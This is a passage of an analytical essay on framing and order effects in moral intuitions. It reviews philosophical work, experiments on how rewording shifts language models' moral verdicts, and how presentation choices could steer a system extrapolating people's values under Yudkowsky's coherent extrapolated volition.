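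Andow suggests that philosophers should rely only on what their intuitions endorse and ignore how strong those intuitions are. When intuitions conflict, philosophers could survey other people or try to explain one intuition away. He admits that ignoring strength may be hard, because people often weigh intuitions without noticing. It would also make reflective equilibrium harder to reach, because when a judgment conflicts with a principle, how firmly a person holds each is often her main guide to which one to give up.

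### Intuitions about what counts as a reason

Some intuitionists rely on intuitions about what counts for or against an act, rather than on verdicts about cases. W. D. Ross thought it self-evident, for example, that keeping a promise counts for an act and harming someone counts against it. He denied that we can ever *know* what we ought to do after weighing all such facts. Philip Stratton-Lake, defending this kind of view, predicted that case order would not affect intuitions about what counts for or against an act. He argued that even someone who would push the man can hardly deny that killing an innocent person counts against doing so.

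*Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) reports six experiments in which participants rated whether one person's death counted against an act and whether saving five counted in its favour. Changing the person acting from "Abigail" to "you" made no detectable difference to these ratings.

In his version of the disease problem, 66% of participants chose the certain programme under the "saved" wording and 20% under the "die" wording. But the wording clearly affected agreement with only one of four statements about reasons. When 400 people were described as dying, 92% agreed that this counted against the certain programme, compared with 74% when the same 400 were described as "not being saved".

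Andow understates one of his results when he calls the effects of framing on these intuitions minor. In his last experiment, where the questions about reasons were clearest, 93% of participants who saw Switch first agreed that saving five people was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley, compared with 75% of those who had already judged Push. The shift in average ratings (d of about 0.7) is at least as large as the usual effect of order on verdicts about Switch. In several experiments, roughly one in five participants also gave answers that seem inconsistent, such as accepting that the bystander's death counts against pushing him but not against diverting the trolley.

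Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many participants had misunderstood the question and answered whether the person should act. He repeated two of the experiments, with 427 and 399 people. Half answered the original questions. The others first said what the person should do, then read a clearer statement about each effect "evaluated on its own" and chose "agree" or "disagree". In the first experiment, agreement was 90% with the new version and 70% with the original. In the second, it was 87% and 66%.

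The order effect also disappeared. With the original questions, 91% agreed that saving five counted in favour of diverting the trolley when Switch came first, compared with 62% when Switch came after Push. With the new version, the figures were 95% and 93%.

This is good evidence that misunderstanding caused much of the instability. But the new statements described the death as a "negative aspect" of the act and the rescue as a "positive aspect", which nearly tells participants the answer. The experiment also couldn't show whether order still changed how strongly people agreed, because there were only two possible answers and almost everyone agreed.

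Stable intuitions of this kind would help Ross, but they leave many verdicts open. People can agree that five lives count in favour of diverting the trolley and one life counts against it, and still disagree about whether to do it. Their verdicts depend on how they weigh these reasons, and the order in which they see the cases may still influence that weighing.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

Sinnott-Armstrong and his critics assume that a change of wording alone should not change how someone values an outcome. Decision theorists call this the extensionality principle. Bermúdez (2020), in *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, asks whether violating this principle can be rational, and his 2022 article *Against extensionality* argues that it can.

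Bermúdez's main example comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon's fleet is stuck on its way to Troy because there is no wind, and a prophet tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical.

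The obvious objection is that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical. If we replace the two descriptions with the one act they describe, he prefers killing Iphigenia to abandoning the fleet, and abandoning the fleet to killing Iphigenia. Whatever he does, he prefers the alternative, so he can't use his preferences to decide what to do.

Bermúdez replies that people's preferences are always between outcomes under a description. Because the two descriptions differ, the chain of preferences doesn't return to its starting point. He thinks such preferences can be rational because some reasons have force only under a particular description, and someone facing a complicated choice should take all of those reasons into account.

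This avoids the formal cycle, but Agamemnon still has to decide. Dohrn (2024) argues in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* that a preference must be able to guide deliberate action, and that quasi-cyclical preferences can't. He defends the orthodox view that people in such dilemmas have conflicting wishes and must resolve them before they prefer either option. Bermúdez answers that people can't always resolve them, because stepping back from a description may weaken the reasons that go with it. Dohrn replies that, even if this is true, it shows only that some reasons won't influence people's preferences, not that preferences depend on descriptions.

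Lau offers a simpler explanation in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*. Someone who says she prefers coffee to tea usually means that she prefers it when all else is equal, and she can still choose tea over a watery, overpriced coffee. Likewise, Agamemnon can prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still conclude that he should sacrifice her in this case. On this account, he still feels the force of both descriptions, which is what makes the example convincing, but he doesn't have preferences he can't act on.

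On either account, Agamemnon can give reasons for both of his reactions. He recoils from the act because Iphigenia is his daughter, and feels bound to do it because a goddess demands it and his people depend on it. If a student in the disease problem prefers the certain programme when "200 people will be saved" and the risky one when "400 people will die", she can only point to the wording, because 400 people die under the certain programme in both versions. This assumes that she doesn't take the numbers as minimums, as Mandel suggests she may. Bermúdez separates such cases from his own, and says that people typically back-pedal when someone points the effect out.

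Looking at a choice under several descriptions can be useful because it may reveal reasons that a person has missed. The word "die" may draw the student's attention to the deaths, which are a reason against the programme. Andow's participants agreed more readily that the 400 counted against the programme when they read that these people would die. But if the "saved" wording made the student overlook the deaths, she should now consider them under both wordings and settle on one answer. It isn't rational to let her answer depend on which description she happened to read.

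The "kill" and "save" wordings of trolley cases are closer to Agamemnon's dilemma, because each mentions a real reason. Readers can reasonably feel torn, but both versions give the same facts, so readers have no reason to judge them differently.

### False, unjustified or unsettled

Suppose a woman approves of diverting the trolley but would have disapproved if she had read Push first. If moral verdicts can be true or false, one of these two is false, but we can't tell from the order effect whether it is the one she gave. Demaree-Cotton notes that philosophers who deny that moral verdicts can be true or false can still call the way she reached hers unacceptable.

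Her verdict could also be true but unjustified, like a correct belief about the time that someone got from a stopped clock. Sinnott-Armstrong argues for this conclusion. How well his argument applies to her depends on how likely another frame was to change her verdict, and on whether she ought to have known this. She can test her verdict by rereading the case in another wording, or by thinking it through again after a different case. If her view stays the same, she has some evidence that it didn't come from the frame, though she may just be remembering her first answer.

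Or she may have had no settled judgment to report. She may have been torn between saving the five and sparing the one until the wording or the previous case swayed her. In that case, neither answer reflects a view she already held, and thinking further would form an opinion rather than uncover one. Choice blindness raises the same possibility for opinions on public issues, if people really failed to notice the switch.

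Most of the experiments can't separate these possibilities, because each participant judged the case only once. Showing participants both versions and recording their reactions would help. Someone who immediately says that the first wording misled her probably already had a view, or at least a principle that settles the question, while someone who stays torn or changes her answer again with the next reframing probably had neither.

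Many people who answered the disease problem may not have had a settled judgment, since they had to pick one of the programmes. Their condemnation of Push seems much more settled, since it barely changes with the order of the cases. Judgments about Switch are harder to classify. Order effects were not detectably smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases than among their colleagues. Either many of these philosophers were wrong about having a stable opinion, or having one protects against order effects less than people expect.

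## Language models asked the same moral question in different ways

A system that carried out Yudkowsky's proposal would have to predict what someone like Fred would conclude after more thought. Someone building it today could describe Fred and the question to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and ask what he would conclude. A good prediction should account for how wording influences Fred, but Fred never reads the model's prompt. Rewording the prompt should therefore not change the prediction, as long as the information about Fred and what he will read stays the same. If the prediction does change, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, and the error comes from the model.

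In most of the experiments below, models gave their own verdicts instead of predictions about a person, so the results are only indirect evidence about systems that make such predictions.

### Everyday conflicts retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models released in 2024 or early 2025 on 2,939 disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that it needed more information.

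Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote every post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather. Two changed the point of view, one by telling the story in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's slang. The other six added a short remark meant to shift the blame, for example that most of the narrator's friends thought he had overreacted. Two people checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

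A model's output is partly random, so it can give different verdicts on identical text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every original post three times to measure this noise. The table shows how often a rewrite's verdict differed from the most common verdict on the original, and how often the three runs of the original did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Added remarks | Identical runs disagreed |
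|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably have a small effect beyond noise, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they don't, since the 7.5% for surface edits is below the 8.3% for noise. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the last column counts a post if *any* of three runs disagreed, while the other columns compare a single new verdict with the majority of three. Measured the second way, noise alone would change roughly a third to two-thirds as many verdicts, or about 3% to 6%.

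The effect of point of view is much larger than noise, but the change of narrator may not be its only cause. The first-person rewrite asks "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?", and someone can be slightly at fault without deserving the insult. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also say they adapted the evaluation prompts to the format of the story. Both differences could have changed some verdicts.

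The added remarks sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though it makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Across all posts, such self-justification made models blame the narrator alone 1.9 percentage points more often. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since a man's refusal to consider that he was wrong may be evidence of how he treated his girlfriend.

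Models changed their verdicts most often when they had originally blamed everyone or no one. They were also more likely to change a verdict after a rewrite if repeated runs on the original post had already produced different verdicts. This resembles the suggestion that people without a settled judgment are the easiest to sway. The changes often mattered to the person asking for advice, because 58% reversed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

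### Changing how the model has to answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate channel for a model's general instructions, changed 22.5%. When they sent only the post, without instructions, the verdict differed 55% of the time.

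Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. The figures don't quite establish this, because the posts were not a random sample. They included equal numbers for which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full collection, models blamed the other party more than half the time, and this was by far their most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore contains more disputes on which models easily change their answer, so 22.8% in this sample may reflect a weaker influence than 24.3% in the full collection.

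The 55% is also uncertain because models given no instructions wrote ordinary advice, which another model had to sort into the five verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time. Still, sorting errors probably can't explain why the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. When models weren't asked for a verdict, they mostly offered support and practical suggestions.

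Even four "reasoning" models, which work through a question at length before answering, changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that telling people to reflect did not protect them from order effects. The models' verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases when they checked their conclusions under all three ways of asking, compared with 76.2% when they never checked. Difficult disputes probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, so this doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts less stable.

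### Stable under one change but not another

Many experiments offer a model two options and then swap their positions. This swap differs from an order effect as defined earlier, because the model doesn't judge another case first. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change models' answers. They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about how closely models agree with people.

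Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. They used the answers to rank seven moral principles, such as loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or whether the answers formed a consistent ranking. A change in one position was enough to count, so most answers may have stayed the same. But in one set, violations of physical care fell from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

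A common remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models seemed to have a neat ranking of principles. But these rankings did not match those in the individual sets, so averaging had hidden the instability.

Training can make a model less sensitive to the order of options. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reported an experiment with a small version of Google's Gemma 4, trained on 156 dilemmas from classic novels:

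1. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory.
2. The same model compared every pair of arguments for quality, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners.

The reward was for arguing well, and the model earned nothing for giving the same verdict on two versions of a dilemma. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on other material:

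| What they measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Siding with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct answers about the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Preferences between two arguments that changed when the arguments swapped places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

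A reply "accepts the user's framing" if it goes along with the assumptions in a request for advice without questioning them. The test doesn't compare two wordings of the same request, so it doesn't measure a framing effect. The third row comes closer, because it measures whether the model sides with whichever party to the conflict tells the story. Training hardly changed this result.

The model itself judged whether its replies accepted the user's framing. Judgments by a larger Gemma model, which had not been through this training, also showed an increase, of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0), although the two models' judgments of individual replies often differed. Two variations of the training also made verdicts more stable when the options were swapped, without reducing acceptance of the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model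 and ran each version once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a model can become more stable under one change but not another. Suppose a model recommends an action whenever a score is above zero. The story adds 1 to the score, and the option's position adds or subtracts 2. The total is +3 or −1, so the position decides the verdict. If training triples the story's weight, the total becomes +5 or +1, and the model recommends the action in either order.

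If someone retells the story so that it contributes −1 instead of +1, it counts as −3 after training. The total is then −1 or −5, depending on the order of the options, so the model rejects the action in either order. Its verdict on each version of the story is stable, but the two verdicts are opposites. Training has made the model more decisive, so the order of the options no longer changes its verdict, but a retelling that changes how it reads the story still can.

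De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the user's message. They have not tested this directly, but adding four carefully chosen example answers to the untrained model's prompt had the same two effects more strongly. Only 2.1% of verdicts changed when the options swapped places, but 29.0% of replies accepted the user's framing. The examples also made the model side with the narrator less often (26.8%), so greater decisiveness doesn't make every problem worse.

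The last row of the table shows that stability on one task may not carry over to another. After training, the model was less sensitive to the order of options when choosing what to do, but more sensitive to order when comparing two arguments.

In 37.9% of the disputes in the Reddit experiment, verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but changed with the point of view. GPT-4.1 changed more verdicts when the instructions moved to the system message (39%) than when the explanation came first (21%), while DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 changed more when the explanation came first. A developer who tested only one of these changes could therefore pick the wrong model for a system that involves the other.

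*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary paraphrases of moral dilemmas with versions that emphasised a value favouring the option a model had originally rejected. Among three small models, paraphrases changed 12% to 14% of decisions, and the value-laden versions changed 33% to 43%. Hwang and colleagues regard the facts as the same in each version, but this is doubtful in some cases. One of their examples describes an online post either as "unsafe for people" or as a contested idea that raises an open debate. Calling the post unsafe adds a claim about harm, and it may be reasonable to respond to it.

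Existing remedies, such as extra instructions in the prompt, did not substantially reduce these changes. Hwang and colleagues had more success with their own method, which alters the model's internal activity to keep its decisions closer to a fixed set of values.

### Emotional words and other languages

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to the description of an action. For example, a narrator who cuts his teenage daughter off from the internet does so "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each action was on a seven-point scale. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen-3-8B, a small model, had the largest average shifts, 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less.

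In another test, Saim and Jiang used sets of similar claims about what someone deserves, some reasonable and some not. Adding an emotion led models to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. In experiments on people, the person judging was supposed to feel the incidental disgust, but here the emotions belong to the person in the story, so they may be morally relevant. Remorse, for instance, *raised* the ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator recognises the harm.

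Translating a question can also change a model's answer. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They measured how well the models' judgments matched human answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On dilemmas and human answers collected separately in each language, agreement averaged 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

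These scores alone can't show that a model contradicts itself, because the human answers also differ between languages. Translated dilemmas with a single set of correct answers are a better test, and the models' judgments varied with the language there too. The models may apply different moral standards in different languages, or they may understand some languages less well. The reasons they gave varied less than their judgments. In its explanations, one of the better models appealed most often to consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed most often to duties. Someone who read only the explanations could therefore miss how much the judgments varied.

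### Compared with people

Only a few of these experiments gave people and models similar tests. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to imitate or advise people facing realistic dilemmas, which is closer to what an extrapolating system would do. They compared the models' answers with those of 285 Americans in one study and 490 people in another. In moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did.

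Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". A model with this tendency might say "no" when asked whether a woman should report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether she should keep quiet. As Cheung and colleagues point out, the phrasing then influences the decision even though the action is the same. On this test, most of the models were more malleable than people. But a model that always answered "no" would look perfectly stable in a test that reworded the question without reversing it.

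Saim and Jiang report that people's ratings did not shift systematically when the descriptions included an emotion, so here too the models seem more malleable than people. The difference should be smaller for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose ratings shifted much less than the small models' did.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that changing the details of a moral dilemma shifted the judgments of people and models by similar amounts, but that people and most models responded most strongly to different changes. They took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and made one of three changes: spelling out the benefits of breaking it, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker. They tested 22 models and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Most of the shifts in models were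 between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. In people, the average shift was 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for benefits, whereas most models responded most strongly to benefits.

Some of these changes are good reasons to judge a case differently, since many people think they owe more to their own child than to a stranger. A model that ignored them would be a worse guide to what people think. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. Conversely, OpenHermes, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for vivid suffering matched theirs fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). With at most 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance, so most of the other comparisons are inconclusive. For an extrapolating system, it matters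 whether the model shifts when people do, and testing it on one version of each case can't show this.

Most models were less prone than people to a version of choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The participants missed 91% of the 200 switches. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the other reply, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

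However, the models could see their earlier answer in the conversation, while the people had only their memory. When the earlier answer gave the choice without reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%. When Wu described the models' choice correctly but pushed them to change it, the typical model changed it in about 91% of cases. The replies were not about moral dilemmas, so moral verdicts might be more or less stable.

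Researchers have not settled whether models are more malleable than people overall, as Wasson and colleagues also say. Models seem more sensitive than people to whether a question invites a "yes" or a "no", and less likely to accept a false record when they can see the true one. None of these experiments asked models to judge Switch after Push, so their results can't be compared with the order effects found in people.

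Malleability is also usually measured differently in models and people. Researchers can give a model both versions of a case, with no memory of the first, and count every verdict that changes. A gap between two groups of people shows only the minimum share whose verdicts would change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a rewording changed 24% of a model's verdicts and produced a 24-point gap between two groups of people, the people could still be more malleable than the model.

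## How much a system that predicts reflection could decide

Even if a system had none of these errors and could predict exactly what Fred would conclude after any series of questions, it would still have to pick the series. Simulating Fred's reflection means simulating him reading the cases in a particular wording and order. If his conclusion depends on the wording and order, so does the prediction, and the system's designers have partly decided what Fred "would want".

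### What the system has to choose

The table matches the main choices to the experiments closest to them. The fourth row comes from Strandberg and colleagues' work on false feedback, and the other rows come from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study.

| Choice | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How to word the options | Philosophers' first answers about a disease or a meltdown | 79% chose the risky programme under "die", 32% under "saved" |
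| Which case comes first | Drop and Switch in two orders | 46% rated them alike when Switch came first, 70% when Drop did |
| Which other cases to include | Non-philosophers' views on double effect | 60% endorsed it after Push, 50% after Drop |
| Which earlier answers to report back | Altered answers on Swedish policy questions | Ratings a week later had moved 5 to 7 points out of 100 towards the false answer |
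| When to stop reflecting | Instructions to reflect on two trolley cases | 39% rated the cases alike with the instructions, 54% without |

The fourth row needs some interpretation, because a well-meaning system would not lie to Fred about his earlier answers. But it can't remind him of all of them. Suppose he approved of diverting the trolley on Monday and disapproved on Friday, after reading Push. Either reminder would be true, but the two might lead him to different conclusions. The choice blindness experiments tested false reminders, so they can only suggest how much a selective true one would matter.

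The system also has to decide whether Fred sees cases one at a time or side by side, which can change his verdicts. When it predicts the conclusions of a whole population, it has to combine them at some point. A comment in the forum discussion *CEV* recommends combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result, because wishes diverge more the further one extrapolates them.

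### Three propositions that can't all be true

In *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004), Natalie Gold and Christian List explain how the order in which a person considers propositions can determine what she concludes. In their model, she considers propositions one at a time and has an initial disposition towards each, which is the answer she would give if she considered it alone. She follows this disposition unless the propositions she has already accepted entail an answer, in which case she accepts that answer.

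On this account, a framing effect occurs only if different presentations lead a person to consider the propositions in different orders, and those orders lead her to different answers. The order can change her answer only if her dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent*, meaning that some of them imply a proposition and others imply its negation. She may not notice the inconsistency, because she never considers all of these dispositions at once.

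The model applies easily to the trolley cases. Suppose Fred is disposed to accept all three of these propositions:

- It is permissible to divert the trolley in Switch.
- Switch and Push are morally alike, so both actions are permissible or both are wrong.
- It is wrong to push the man in Push.

Any two of them are compatible, but they imply that the third is false. Fred's conclusion therefore depends on which two he considers first:

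| Fred first accepts | He then has to conclude |
|---|---|
| Diverting is permissible, and the cases are alike | Pushing is permissible |
| Diverting is permissible, and pushing is wrong | The cases are not alike |
| The cases are alike, and pushing is wrong | Diverting is wrong |

The six possible orders lead to three possible conclusions, with two orders leading to each. Fred reasons correctly every time and ends up with a consistent view. Someone who saw only his final view would find nothing wrong with it.

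The experiments only partly fit this model. It predicts that Fred will accept pushing if he considers Switch first and then how similar the two cases are. But real people mostly still rate Push as clearly bad after judging Switch. The model treats all dispositions as equally easy to override, while people seem to hold some much more firmly than others.

Suppose nothing will persuade Fred to accept pushing. He will decide that the cases differ if he settles his view of Switch before considering whether they are alike, but that diverting is wrong if he considers the similarity first. Reading Push first could lead him to think diverting is wrong by making him notice the similarity while he is still making up his mind about Switch. That would explain why order changes ratings of Switch much more than ratings of Push, though the explanation based on causal paths predicts a similar pattern.

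Combining people's conclusions can bring the conflict back. Suppose a third of the population reaches each of the three conclusions in the table. Two-thirds then think diverting is permissible, two-thirds think the cases are alike, and two-thirds think pushing is wrong. These three majority views can't all be true, even though each person's views are consistent. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. A system that extrapolated each person's views separately and then counted votes might therefore have to choose an order a second time, for the group.

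### Measuring leverage

Leverage is how much a predicted conclusion changes when the system changes only the wording, order or feedback. For a population, let p(x) be the share of people the system predicts will accept a conclusion under presentation x. Leverage is the highest p(x) minus the lowest across all the presentations the system may choose from, so allowing more presentations can increase leverage but never reduce it.

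Suppose everyone who gave Drop and Switch the same rating counts as accepting the proposition "Drop and Switch are morally alike". In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample, 46% accepted it when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first, a difference of 24 points. Under majority rule, the proposition fails in the first order and passes in the second, so a system could get either result by choosing the order, without misreporting anyone's answer.

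The application to AI is this report's inference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to answer a questionnaire, not to vote. The inference also assumes that the system's simulated people would show the same order effect as real people.

A similar gap can leave the decision unchanged. Push and Switch received the same rating from 24% of people in one order and 45% in the other, so the leverage is 21 points, but the proposition that they are alike fails in both orders. The order changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the two figures. For Drop and Switch, the outcome would still depend on the order if the rule required a two-thirds majority, but the proposition would fail in both orders if it required three-quarters.

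The example is less certain than the two percentages make it look. The comparison included 671 people, or about 335 per order if they split evenly, so the true figure behind the 46% could be from 41% to 51%, which includes a slight majority. The gap between the two percentages is more certain, at roughly 17 to 31 points. Equal ratings are also an imperfect sign that someone considers two cases alike, because a person who answers 4 and 5 may see no important difference.

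More seriously, people rated the first case before they knew what the second would be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask them afterwards whether the two cases were alike. The gap might shrink if a system let the simulated Fred go back and change his first rating.

On the other hand, the leverage of 24 points assumes that the system uses the same order for everybody. Suppose that 5% of people go against the trend and rate the cases alike only when Switch comes first. A system that chose the order for each person could then push acceptance up to 75% or down to 41%, a leverage of 34 points.

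Leverage can exist without anyone manipulating the result. If a designer picks the order by tossing a coin, the outcome depends on the toss, but the designer doesn't control it. To control it, the designer would have to know, or be able to find out, which order leads to which conclusion. A system that predicts people well would have that knowledge.

### Spread, muddle and the rule against guessing

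Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal includes a safeguard against some of this. The extrapolated people would know more, think faster, be more like the people they want to be, and have matured further together. The system would act only where their wishes were *coherent*, meaning in sufficient agreement.

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far the system can rely on an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is high when the system can't predict a single outcome. There may be a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random, unknown or too complicated to calculate.
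- *Muddle* is high when wishes contradict each other. A person might not want a banana if he got one, and complain about the lack of one if he didn't.
- *Distance* is high when it would be hard to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long one he would find the wish incomprehensible.

When spread and muddle are too high, the system must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend its work, or shut down in an orderly way instead of guessing. It also needs more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent one.

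Yudkowsky also weights wishes by their strength and clarity instead of counting a simple majority, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he later wrote more simply that the system acts to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

Whether these measures detect an order effect depends on how the system uses them. Suppose Fred would say Drop and Switch are alike if he read Drop first, but different if he read Switch first. A system that simulates only one order can predict his answer confidently, so it finds no spread. It also finds no muddle, because he is consistent within that order. Only a system that simulates both orders would detect the difference. Yudkowsky mentions working a question out "both ways and computing the spread", but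 he is discussing the limits of prediction, not question order.

If designers did count order as a source of spread, his approach could remove the leverage in the worked example. Assume that nobody goes against the trend. Then 46% of people rate Drop and Switch alike in either order, 30% rate them differently in either order, and the other 24% give ratings that depend on the order. If the system ignores this last group, 61% of the rest rate the cases alike, whichever order it uses. There is still a majority if some people do go against the trend, because those who always rate the cases alike outnumber those who never do by 16 percentage points.

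But ignoring people whose views are unstable is a substantial decision, because they may be the ones who see the force of both sides. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much spread is too much or how to weigh it against strength of feeling. He calls the three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. In a passage he added two days after writing the essay, he calls the essay obsolete and says that the rules about agreement belong mainly in a later system, which humanity's extrapolated volition would design for itself.

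Yudkowsky's higher bar for bringing things about could introduce another effect of wording. In the disease problem, the same programme can be described as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. If a proposal to prevent deaths needed less agreement than one to bring about survival, the description might determine whether the programme passed. Yudkowsky could reply that his rule concerns how narrowly an action restricts the possible futures, which doesn't depend on wording. This works as long as the system compares the futures themselves instead of descriptions of them.

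Yudkowsky accepts that designers will have a large influence. He says that different starting definitions of volition might all lead to the same final definition, or each settle into a different one. If designers inspect the predicted outcome and find it terrible, they could stop and try another method, but he thinks about three attempts should be enough, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Looking through sixteen outcomes for a good one would be four bits, which he considers far too many.

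Choosing between two orders of presentation supplies at most one bit of information, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. If a system faced ten separate questions like the one about Drop and Switch, its designers could choose among 1,024 combinations of answers by setting the order for each.

He also considers a "Last Judge", a person who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. Such a judge might stop a disaster. But a judge who sees only one outcome can't tell that a different order would have produced another, and might have approved either one.

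### Carlsmith's doubts about a single reflective answer

The argument so far assumes that Fred has a real reflective conclusion, which a badly chosen order might hide. Carlsmith (2021) questions this assumption in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person, better informed and thinking more clearly, would value it.

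The view is easy to apply to an imaginary robot whose goal is written in one place in its code, because its designers can give it more knowledge and intelligence and then check that the goal hasn't changed. But a person's desires, principles and habits of thought are intertwined and often conflict, and idealization is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. The result can't be checked against the person's "true" values, because on this view those values are whatever idealization produces.

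Someone therefore has to choose the idealizing procedure in another way. Carlsmith considers three, and finds problems with each.

One option is to choose a procedure that seems right for everyone, such as giving the person full information. But two versions of her might learn the same facts, read the same books and have the same experiences in different orders, and end up with different values. Full information also doesn't settle how much weight she should give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition, and if facts alone could not settle her basic values before, having all of them won't help.

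Another option is to use whatever procedure the person favours now. But she may be as divided about procedures as about everything else, and choosing a procedure to resolve that division raises the same problem. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best one. This option would also make her present opinions about procedure immune to criticism, although she might give them up if she saw where they led.

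The last option is to use the procedure that she would favour after idealization. This is circular, and too many procedures pass the test. Successful brainwashing would pass, because it would leave her grateful for having been brainwashed. Fred's case is similar on a smaller scale. Whichever of the three conclusions he reaches, he can approve of how he got there because it led to what he now believes.

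It is also hard to say which influences a good procedure should include. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but regularly turns readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing until he reads it, and then see it as a revelation. One possible test, which Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman, is to distrust any process that could have persuaded the reader of anything.

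False feedback seems to fail this test, since people accepted reversals in both directions. Order effects are harder to classify. Reading Push first lowers ratings of Switch because of what happens in Push, and a version in which the push saves nobody did not have this effect. So order effects might pass the test, even though few people would accept order as a reason. The test could also exclude too much. Carlsmith points out that people grow attached to their families and home towns in much the same way wherever they grow up, and the test might rule out those attachments.

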